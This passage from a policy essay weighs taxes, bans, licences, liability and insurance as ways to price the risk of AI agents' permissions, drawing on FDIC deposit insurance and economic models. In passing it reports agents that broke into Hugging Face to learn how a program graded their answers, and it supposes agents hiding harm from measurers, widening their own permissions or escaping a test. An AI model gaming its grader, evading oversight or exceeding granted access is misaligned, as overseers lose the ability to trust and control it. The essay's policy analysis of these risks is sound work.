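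In March 2023, by contrast, customers of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank withdrew billions of dollars within days, and both banks collapsed. About nine-tenths of their deposits were above the insurance limit, which gave customers a strong reason to run. Yet examiners had rated Signature satisfactory overall until the final weekend. On its scorecard for large banks, the FDIC also gave better scores for "core deposits", which it treats as stable. Its definition of them included uninsured money in ordinary current accounts, some of which customers were among the first to withdraw.

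A tax on permissions could have the same serious flaw, because it would count an approval rule as a sign of safety even if staff had stopped reading the requests. The FDIC learns from each bank failure and can change its multipliers. A tax authority could do the same with small accidents, but a score that works well for mistaken refunds may fail for an agent trying to avoid oversight, just as a score based on bad loans failed to predict a bank run.

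The FDIC's response also produced an example of under-reporting. In May 2023, it proposed a special charge on uninsured deposits to recover its losses. In July, it warned that some banks had lowered their reported uninsured deposits by leaving out those backed by collateral or belonging to their own subsidiaries. Some banks may have misunderstood the form. But this happened even though banks have examiners, auditors and standard accounts, none of which exist for an AI agent's permissions.

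The FDIC based the special charge on deposits at the end of 2022, so banks could reduce it afterwards only by changing what they reported, not how they did business. That suited a charge meant to recover money already spent, but a tax on AI agents is meant to change what companies do next. It would have to be adjusted as agents' permissions change, and even then some companies will put more effort into how they report those permissions than into changing the agents.

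## Who should pay, at what rate, and whether a tax suits this risk

The law has to specify who owes the tax. The deployer sets the agent's permissions, while the provider sets the defaults and sees much of what the agent does. One proposal would make the agent itself liable for the tax.

### Deployer or provider

The deployer is the natural choice to pay the tax because it can narrow the agent's permissions. If the furniture shop owes £100 a year more when its agent can refund any amount than when refunds are limited to £50, the manager can decide whether the extra freedom is worth £100. But the tax authority would have to deal with every business that uses an agent, and many of them know little about the risk.

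Providers are few enough for an authority to audit them all, but taxing them may give shops little incentive to restrict their agents. Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers and owes £100 for each of the 200 that run an agent with no refund limit. The simplest way to recover the £20,000 is to charge every customer £20 more. A shop that then restores its limit cuts the provider's tax by £100 but its own bill by only 10p. If the provider instead adds £100 to the price of the unlimited setting, the shop saves the full £100. The provider can't always price this way, because it can't see a limit that the payment company enforces.

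Faivre and Cen separate the taxpayer, who owes a tax, from the remitter, who sends the money to the government. With a sales tax, the buyer owes the money and the seller sends it. The shop could likewise owe the tax on its permissions while the provider collects it with the monthly bill. The provider would owe tax only on what the shop can't change, such as a default setting the provider has locked. In most of the 2026 incidents, one AI company was both provider and deployer, so it would have owed the whole tax.

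Whoever owes the tax may pass some of it on to others. Elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity supplied or demanded changes when the price changes by 1%. In a competitive market, the buyers' share of the tax is the elasticity of supply divided by the sum of the elasticities of supply and demand. If supply has an elasticity of 3 and demand has an elasticity of 1, a £100 tax raises the price by about £75, and the provider bears the other £25. A furniture shop that pays this higher price for an agent may then charge more for its sofas.

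A tax passed on to customers still discourages wide permissions if it raises the price of those permissions. If it raises the price of every agent instead, companies will buy fewer agents, including harmless ones.

### Taxing the agent itself

*Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the AI system a legal person that pays its own tax, much as the law did with companies. The paper calls an AI system autonomous if neither its programmers nor its owner can dictate, replicate or predict what it will do, because it learns from experience, and it counts ChatGPT as autonomous. This definition concerns the model rather than its permissions, so the shop's agent would qualify with or without a refund limit.

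Under their scheme, the owner would be strictly liable for whatever the AI does, so victims would not have to prove fault. The owner could escape this liability by placing the AI in a shell, a company with no other assets. The AI would pay tax on its income, at a rate that rises with its score on an index of harms. The countries where its users live would collect the tax, because servers and programmers can move more easily than a population of users.

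Avi-Yonah's *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) compares the index to the environmental and social ratings that investors use for companies. The index might, for example, count how often a model makes things up. In an interview with Michigan Law, his law school, he also suggests giving the agent a bank account and telling it to maximise the balance by all lawful means. The agent would then avoid doing harm to pay less tax.

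The obvious objection is that the agent's tax falls on its owner. The agent has no use for the money in its account, and whatever remains after tax ultimately belongs to the company behind it. Avi-Yonah and colleagues accept this in their abstract, which describes the tax as an incentive for the corporate owner. Legal personality would then serve mainly to keep the tax away from the owner's other business. That is useful for a company like Google, which does much besides AI, but separate accounts might achieve it too. Avi-Yonah and colleagues cite Christina Dimitropoulou, who thinks that personhood for tax purposes alone would cost more to administer than it is worth, but they reply that it would let existing tax law apply to AI without a new rule for every case.

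If the incentive did work on the agent, it could be dangerous, because an agent can increase its balance either by doing less harm or by hiding harm from whoever measures it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how a program graded their answers. Giving an agent a bank account and telling it to increase the balance also grants it wide autonomy.

Income is a poor tax base for this risk. The agents in the 2026 tests earned nothing, so they would have owed nothing whatever the tax rate. The shell companies add to the problem, because a company with no other assets can't compensate anyone for a disaster. Avi-Yonah expects every AI company to use a shell, and cites asbestos as a precedent.

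The harm index is the most useful part of the proposal. A tax on permissions also needs someone to decide how much more to charge for a strong model than for a weak one. Avi-Yonah worries most about who would set the index's scores, and he prefers an outside agency to the IRS.

### The price of an improbable disaster

The right rate depends on the probability of a disaster that has never happened. The table varies only that probability. It assumes the disaster would cost £1 trillion and spreads the expected harm evenly over 10 million deployments.

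| Chance of the disaster in a year | Expected harm in a year | Charge per deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | £10 million | £1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £100 million | £10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | £1 billion | £100 |
| 1 in 100 | £10 billion | £1,000 |

The furniture shop would ignore a £1 charge but might give up its agent if the charge were £1,000. Reasonable people could defend any row of the table, because no record of past disasters can rule out any of the rows.

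The cost of the disaster is just as uncertain. If it killed all 8 billion people and the government valued each life at £2 million, the loss would be £16,000 trillion, not counting everyone who would have been born later. Even at a probability of 1 in 100,000, the charge would be £16,000 per deployment, which would amount to a ban for most businesses.

Dividing the harm evenly is also wrong, because the risk may not rise in proportion to the number of deployments. If it comes almost entirely from a few hundred agents inside AI laboratories, one more furniture shop using an agent adds no risk and should pay no tax. If agents are more dangerous when they can cooperate, an extra one could add more than the average harm. For example, if the probability of harm rises with the square of the number of deployments, the last one adds twice the average, so the £100 in the third row should be £200.

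Faivre and Cen suggest that a government unsure of the harm can set the rate low and phase it in. This limits the damage to useful activity, but it leaves much of the risk unpriced if the true probability is near the bottom of the table. A government could also choose a goal, such as halving the number of agents that act freely on the internet, and raise the rate until companies meet it. It would not need to estimate the harm of each deployment, but it would be choosing a quantity, and it might do better to impose that quantity directly.

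### When a limit beats a price

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared taxes with limits. A regulator that knew everything could get the same result from either, because it could work out which tax would lead companies to the quantity it wants. But a regulator rarely knows how much companies would lose by cutting back. It can set a tax, which caps what companies will pay to avoid a unit of harm, without knowing how much harm they will do, or it can limit the harm without knowing what the limit will cost them.

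Whether a tax or a limit is better depends on which mistake does more damage. Suppose a company is deciding how many copies of an agent to run. The regulator believes that the first hundred copies are worth £12 an hour and that each further hundred is worth £1 less. It wants the company to run 800 copies, at which point another hundred would be worth £4 an hour. It can either charge £4 an hour per hundred copies or set a limit of 800.

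The regulator may have misjudged the value by £2 in either direction. The company would run 1,000 copies or 600 with the tax, but 800 either way with the limit. The table shows the hourly loss compared with the ideal number of copies.

| Harm to outsiders | Actual starting value | Loss with the tax | Loss with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at £4 per hundred copies | £14 or £10 | £0 | £2 |
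| None up to 700 copies, then rising by £4 with each further hundred | £14 | £6.40 | £0.40 |
| The same | £10 | £4.40 | £0.40 |

A tax works perfectly when each extra copy of an agent adds the same harm, because the company knows what the copies are worth and adjusts how many it runs. If harm rises steeply with the number of copies, the tax lets a company with valuable work run far more than the safe number. A limit on the number of copies is slightly wrong in both cases.

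Weitzman showed that when marginal value and marginal harm are straight lines, a tax beats a limit by σ²(B − D)/2B². Here B is how steeply the marginal value to the company falls, D is how steeply the marginal harm rises, and σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the value. With steady harm, B is 1, D is 0 and σ² is 4, which gives the £2 in the table. If D is larger than B, the limit is better. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) explain in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that this is because a small error in the price causes a large error in the quantity when companies' marginal costs are fairly flat.

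The formula doesn't include uncertainty about the harm, so the thousandfold range of probabilities is no reason in itself to prefer a limit. A company responds to a £4 tax in the same way however dangerous its agents are. But the case for a limit is stronger if agents tend to be most valuable when they are most dangerous. A more capable model makes wide permissions more useful and probably riskier, so companies would pay the tax and expand just when they should hold back.

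Avi-Yonah's main example favours a tax over a ban. The United States tried to ban alcohol, failed, and now discourages drinking with taxes. But millions of people drink, and one more drink usually does modest harm. Ordinary agent permissions may be similar, since a refund limit of £60 is only a little riskier than one of £50. The harm probably rises steeply where an agent can widen its own permissions, or where thousands of copies can cooperate, as in the Hugging Face attack. A government that wants to set a limit in those cases has only a few incidents to guide it.

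### When companies and regulators disagree

Guerreiro and colleagues find another problem with taxes when a company believes its product is safer than the regulator thinks it is. Suppose the regulator thinks an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing £1 billion of damage, an expected harm of £1 million. The company puts the chance at 1 in 100,000, so it expects only £10,000 of harm. If the agent will earn £200,000, the company will therefore release it even if it must pay for any damage.

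Their model has a single developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release an algorithm to everyone or test it on a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the algorithm is, but it also exposes more people to harm. In the second period, the developer releases the algorithm or withdraws it.

In this model, a tax on actual damage works if everyone agrees about the risk but fails if the developer is more optimistic. A tax based on the regulator's estimate works better. Once the test results are in, the regulator can charge nothing for a beneficial algorithm and take all the revenue from a harmful one, which the developer then withdraws. During the test period, however, developers with different beliefs want tests of different sizes, and a single tax rate can suit only the average developer. The regulator could adjust the tax to each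 developer's beliefs, but developers would pretend to be more worried than they are to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator cap the number of test users, look at the results, and then approve the algorithm or order its withdrawal. This doesn't require the regulator to know what anyone believes. No developer in the model is more cautious than the regulator, so when the regulator wants a test, every developer tests on as many users as the cap allows.

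A test of μ users reveals the harm with probability (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of test users that would reveal it for certain. The best test size is κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ, where N is the population and Λ is the value of an informed decision later relative to the net harm of one more test user now. If N is 10 million, κ is 1 million, α is 0.5 and Λ is 0.02, the best test has 10,000 users and a 10% chance of revealing the harm. If Λ is 0.1 instead, the best test has 250,000 users and a 50% chance.

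Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of a limited test. The regulator could test permissions in a similar way by letting a provider offer unlimited refunds in fifty shops, then studying the logs before deciding whether to allow them everywhere.

This idea is weak for loss of control because the model assumes a small test does little harm. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, and a more capable agent that escaped from one could do unlimited damage. Guerreiro and colleagues briefly consider a first release that nobody can reverse. In that case, the best policy is to allow algorithms whose benefits exceed the expected harm and forbid the rest, which brings back the problem of estimating the harm.

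The model also measures success by the regulator's beliefs, so if the regulator is too pessimistic, the cap will hold back useful products. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that taxes on actual damage work well where developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree, and courts can enforce payment. They also cite work by Joshua Gans in which a tax set in advance gives the ideal result, though his model doesn't include the private disagreements about risk that are in theirs.

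The findings are less damaging to a permissions tax than the headline suggests, because the tax uses the regulator's estimate, and in the model a tax based on such an estimate fails only in the test period. The shop's agent is an established product doing routine work, so a tax may be more suitable for it than for an experiment in an AI laboratory.

### Rules, licences and liability

A least-privilege rule would forbid companies from giving an agent any permission that its job doesn't need. This works well when the permission is useless to the company, as when the shop's agent can browse the web but never does, but less well when the permission has some value. A higher refund limit always saves the manager some time, so the shop can always claim to need it. A tax avoids that argument because the shop pays for the higher limit and decides whether it is worth the money. A least-privilege rule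 also has no effect on how many agents companies run.

Under a licensing system, a company needs approval before it grants an agent a permission. An official can assess the model, its permissions and its oversight together, which no formula does well. But if 100,000 businesses each changed one setting a month, officials would receive 1.2 million applications a year. Licences therefore make sense only for rare and dangerous deployments.

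Liability needs no inspectors and no advance estimate of the harm, because a court works out the damage afterwards. Its main defect is that a company can't pay more than it has. If a company with £1 million of assets runs an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing £1 billion of damage, the expected harm is £1 million, but the company can expect to pay only £1,000. A £5,000 safeguard that halved the risk would cut the expected harm by £500,000 but save the company only £500 on average, so the company wouldn't buy it.

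Guerreiro and colleagues find that a cap on liability strengthens the case for acting before the harm occurs. In their model, a tax set in advance still leads to the right release decision, but again leads to a test of the wrong size.

Liability also depends on victims noticing the harm and showing who caused it. Some victims in Anthropic's incidents did not notice. Lawsuits are also slow. Avi-Yonah recalls that Google's case over its scanning of library books lasted ten years. Still, liability complements a tax well for ordinary accidents, because courts can consider details that the tax formula misses, such as whether anyone read the logs.

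### Insurance and credits

Compulsory insurance would turn uncertain future damages into a premium that the company pays now. An insurer could charge the shop more for a £500 refund limit than for a £50 one, and it could lose its own money if it underestimated the risk. Unlike a tax authority, it would also lose customers to rivals if it charged careful companies too much.

But insurers seem reluctant to cover AI liabilities. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a 2025 Financial Times report that major insurers were trying to exclude them from corporate policies. Insurers have a financial interest in these exclusions, which protect them from claims and let them sell separate cover later at a higher price. Their reluctance suggests that they find the risk hard to price, but it doesn't necessarily mean the risk is large.

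Insurers have good reason to worry about many agents failing together. Suppose 10,000 shops each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a £100,000 loss every year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or £1 million. If all the shops use the same model and a single fault would hit them all at once, the average is still £1 million a year, but a bad year costs £1 billion. Few insurers would cover that risk without government backing. The premiums would then resemble those American banks pay for deposit insurance, and the government would again be setting the price.

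A tax credit would reward safeguards instead of charging for risk. Faivre and Cen discuss lower taxes for companies whose systems do well on safety benchmarks, but they warn that companies may learn to pass the benchmarks without making their systems much safer. The permissions tax is already lower for agents with narrower permissions, so a credit should reward safeguards that the tax can't measure directly, for example when an agent passes a test with planted refund requests.

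A credit can also increase the total risk by making agents cheaper. Suppose it persuades companies to add a safeguard that cuts each agent's expected harm from £60 to £40. If companies then run 160 agents instead of 100, the total expected harm rises from £6,000 to £6,400. Capping the credit at the tax a company owes avoids the largest increases.

### Lost delegation and paid-for recklessness

The strongest economic objection to the tax is that it falls on unsupervised work, which is the reason people use agents. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that a tax on computing power would discourage companies, especially small ones, from adopting AI and drive investment abroad. Under a tax on permissions, a company could use as much computing power as it liked without paying, as long as its agents only read and drafted. But the tax would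 fall directly on delegation, which may provide much of the benefit of using agents.

The tax's effect on the shop depends on the rate. If the manager spent two minutes approving each of the two hundred daily replies, she would need almost seven hours a day, which would cost the shop £100 at £15 an hour. At ten pence a point, the shop would owe £4.80 on its original return of 48 points. No sensible owner would give up the agent's freedom and spend £100 a day on approvals to save £4.80 in tax. At this rate, the tax would therefore discourage very little useful delegation, but it would also do little to make the shop more careful.

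If the tax applies where companies use agents, as Avi-Yonah proposes for his own tax, a company can't avoid it by moving its servers abroad, though it could still move the work itself. A country with such a tax would also remain exposed to break-ins by agents running elsewhere.

The opposite objection is that the tax would let companies pay to be reckless. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may treat a tax as a moral licence and carry on as before, and they consider this most worrying where money can't undo the harm, as with unsafe AI development. They reply that taxing an activity without forbidding it can also be an advantage, because a ban may be too strong. That answer is good for refund limits but poor for OpenAI's hacking tests, where the tax at ten cents a point would have been about $24,000, an amount a company that size would hardly notice.

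The law could weaken the idea that paying the tax buys permission to be careless by stating that payment is no defence in court, so the company remains liable for any harm. It could also require a company to stop an agent that causes a serious incident, however much tax the company has paid. But neither rule would help after a catastrophe, so the law should ban the most dangerous agents.

### A ban, a charge and an exemption

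A mixed system would use each instrument where it works best:

| Band | Which agents | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Strong models that can act freely outside and can also widen their own permissions or start copies without limit; strong models that run hacking tests with their safeguards off | A ban, unless a regulator grants a licence |
| Middle | Other agents that act outside without approval | A tax on permissions that is higher for stronger models |
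| Bottom | Agents that only read and draft, or that use a few narrow tools with a small spending limit | No tax and no return |

The ban would cover the most dangerous agents, for which a tax works worst, so the government would no longer have to choose a row for them in the table of disaster probabilities. For agents in the middle band, it could start from the cost of smaller accidents, which happen often enough to measure, and add an amount for the chance of worse ones. That amount would still be a guess, but a mistake in it would matter less.

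In the 2025 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues argue that banning only high-risk algorithms is not enough, because developers would still test and release moderately risky ones too widely. They would address this with caps and approvals. But a tax is more practical for millions of small deployments, because no regulator could review them all.

The furniture shop, with its £50 limit and small daily budget, would be in the bottom band. If it removed the limit, it would move to the middle band and start paying. OpenAI's hacking tests would have needed a licence, with conditions that a tax can't impose. The licence could have required OpenAI to stop after the first break-in in June and restart only after an outsider had checked the repairs.

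Companies will design agents to fall just inside the cheaper band, so the tax should rise from almost nothing at the bottom of the middle band to a very high rate near the top. A company would then gain little by stopping just short of the ban. Both the tax and the ban would miss an agent that gains wider access without anyone knowing.

The boundaries between the bands would have to move over time. Avi-Yonah criticises the EU's AI Act for sorting AI systems into levels of risk, because the technology changes faster than the law. AISI's test on a simulated company suggests a network connection that belongs in the middle band for one model may belong in the top band for its successor. A regulator would therefore need the power to reclassify models without waiting for a new law.
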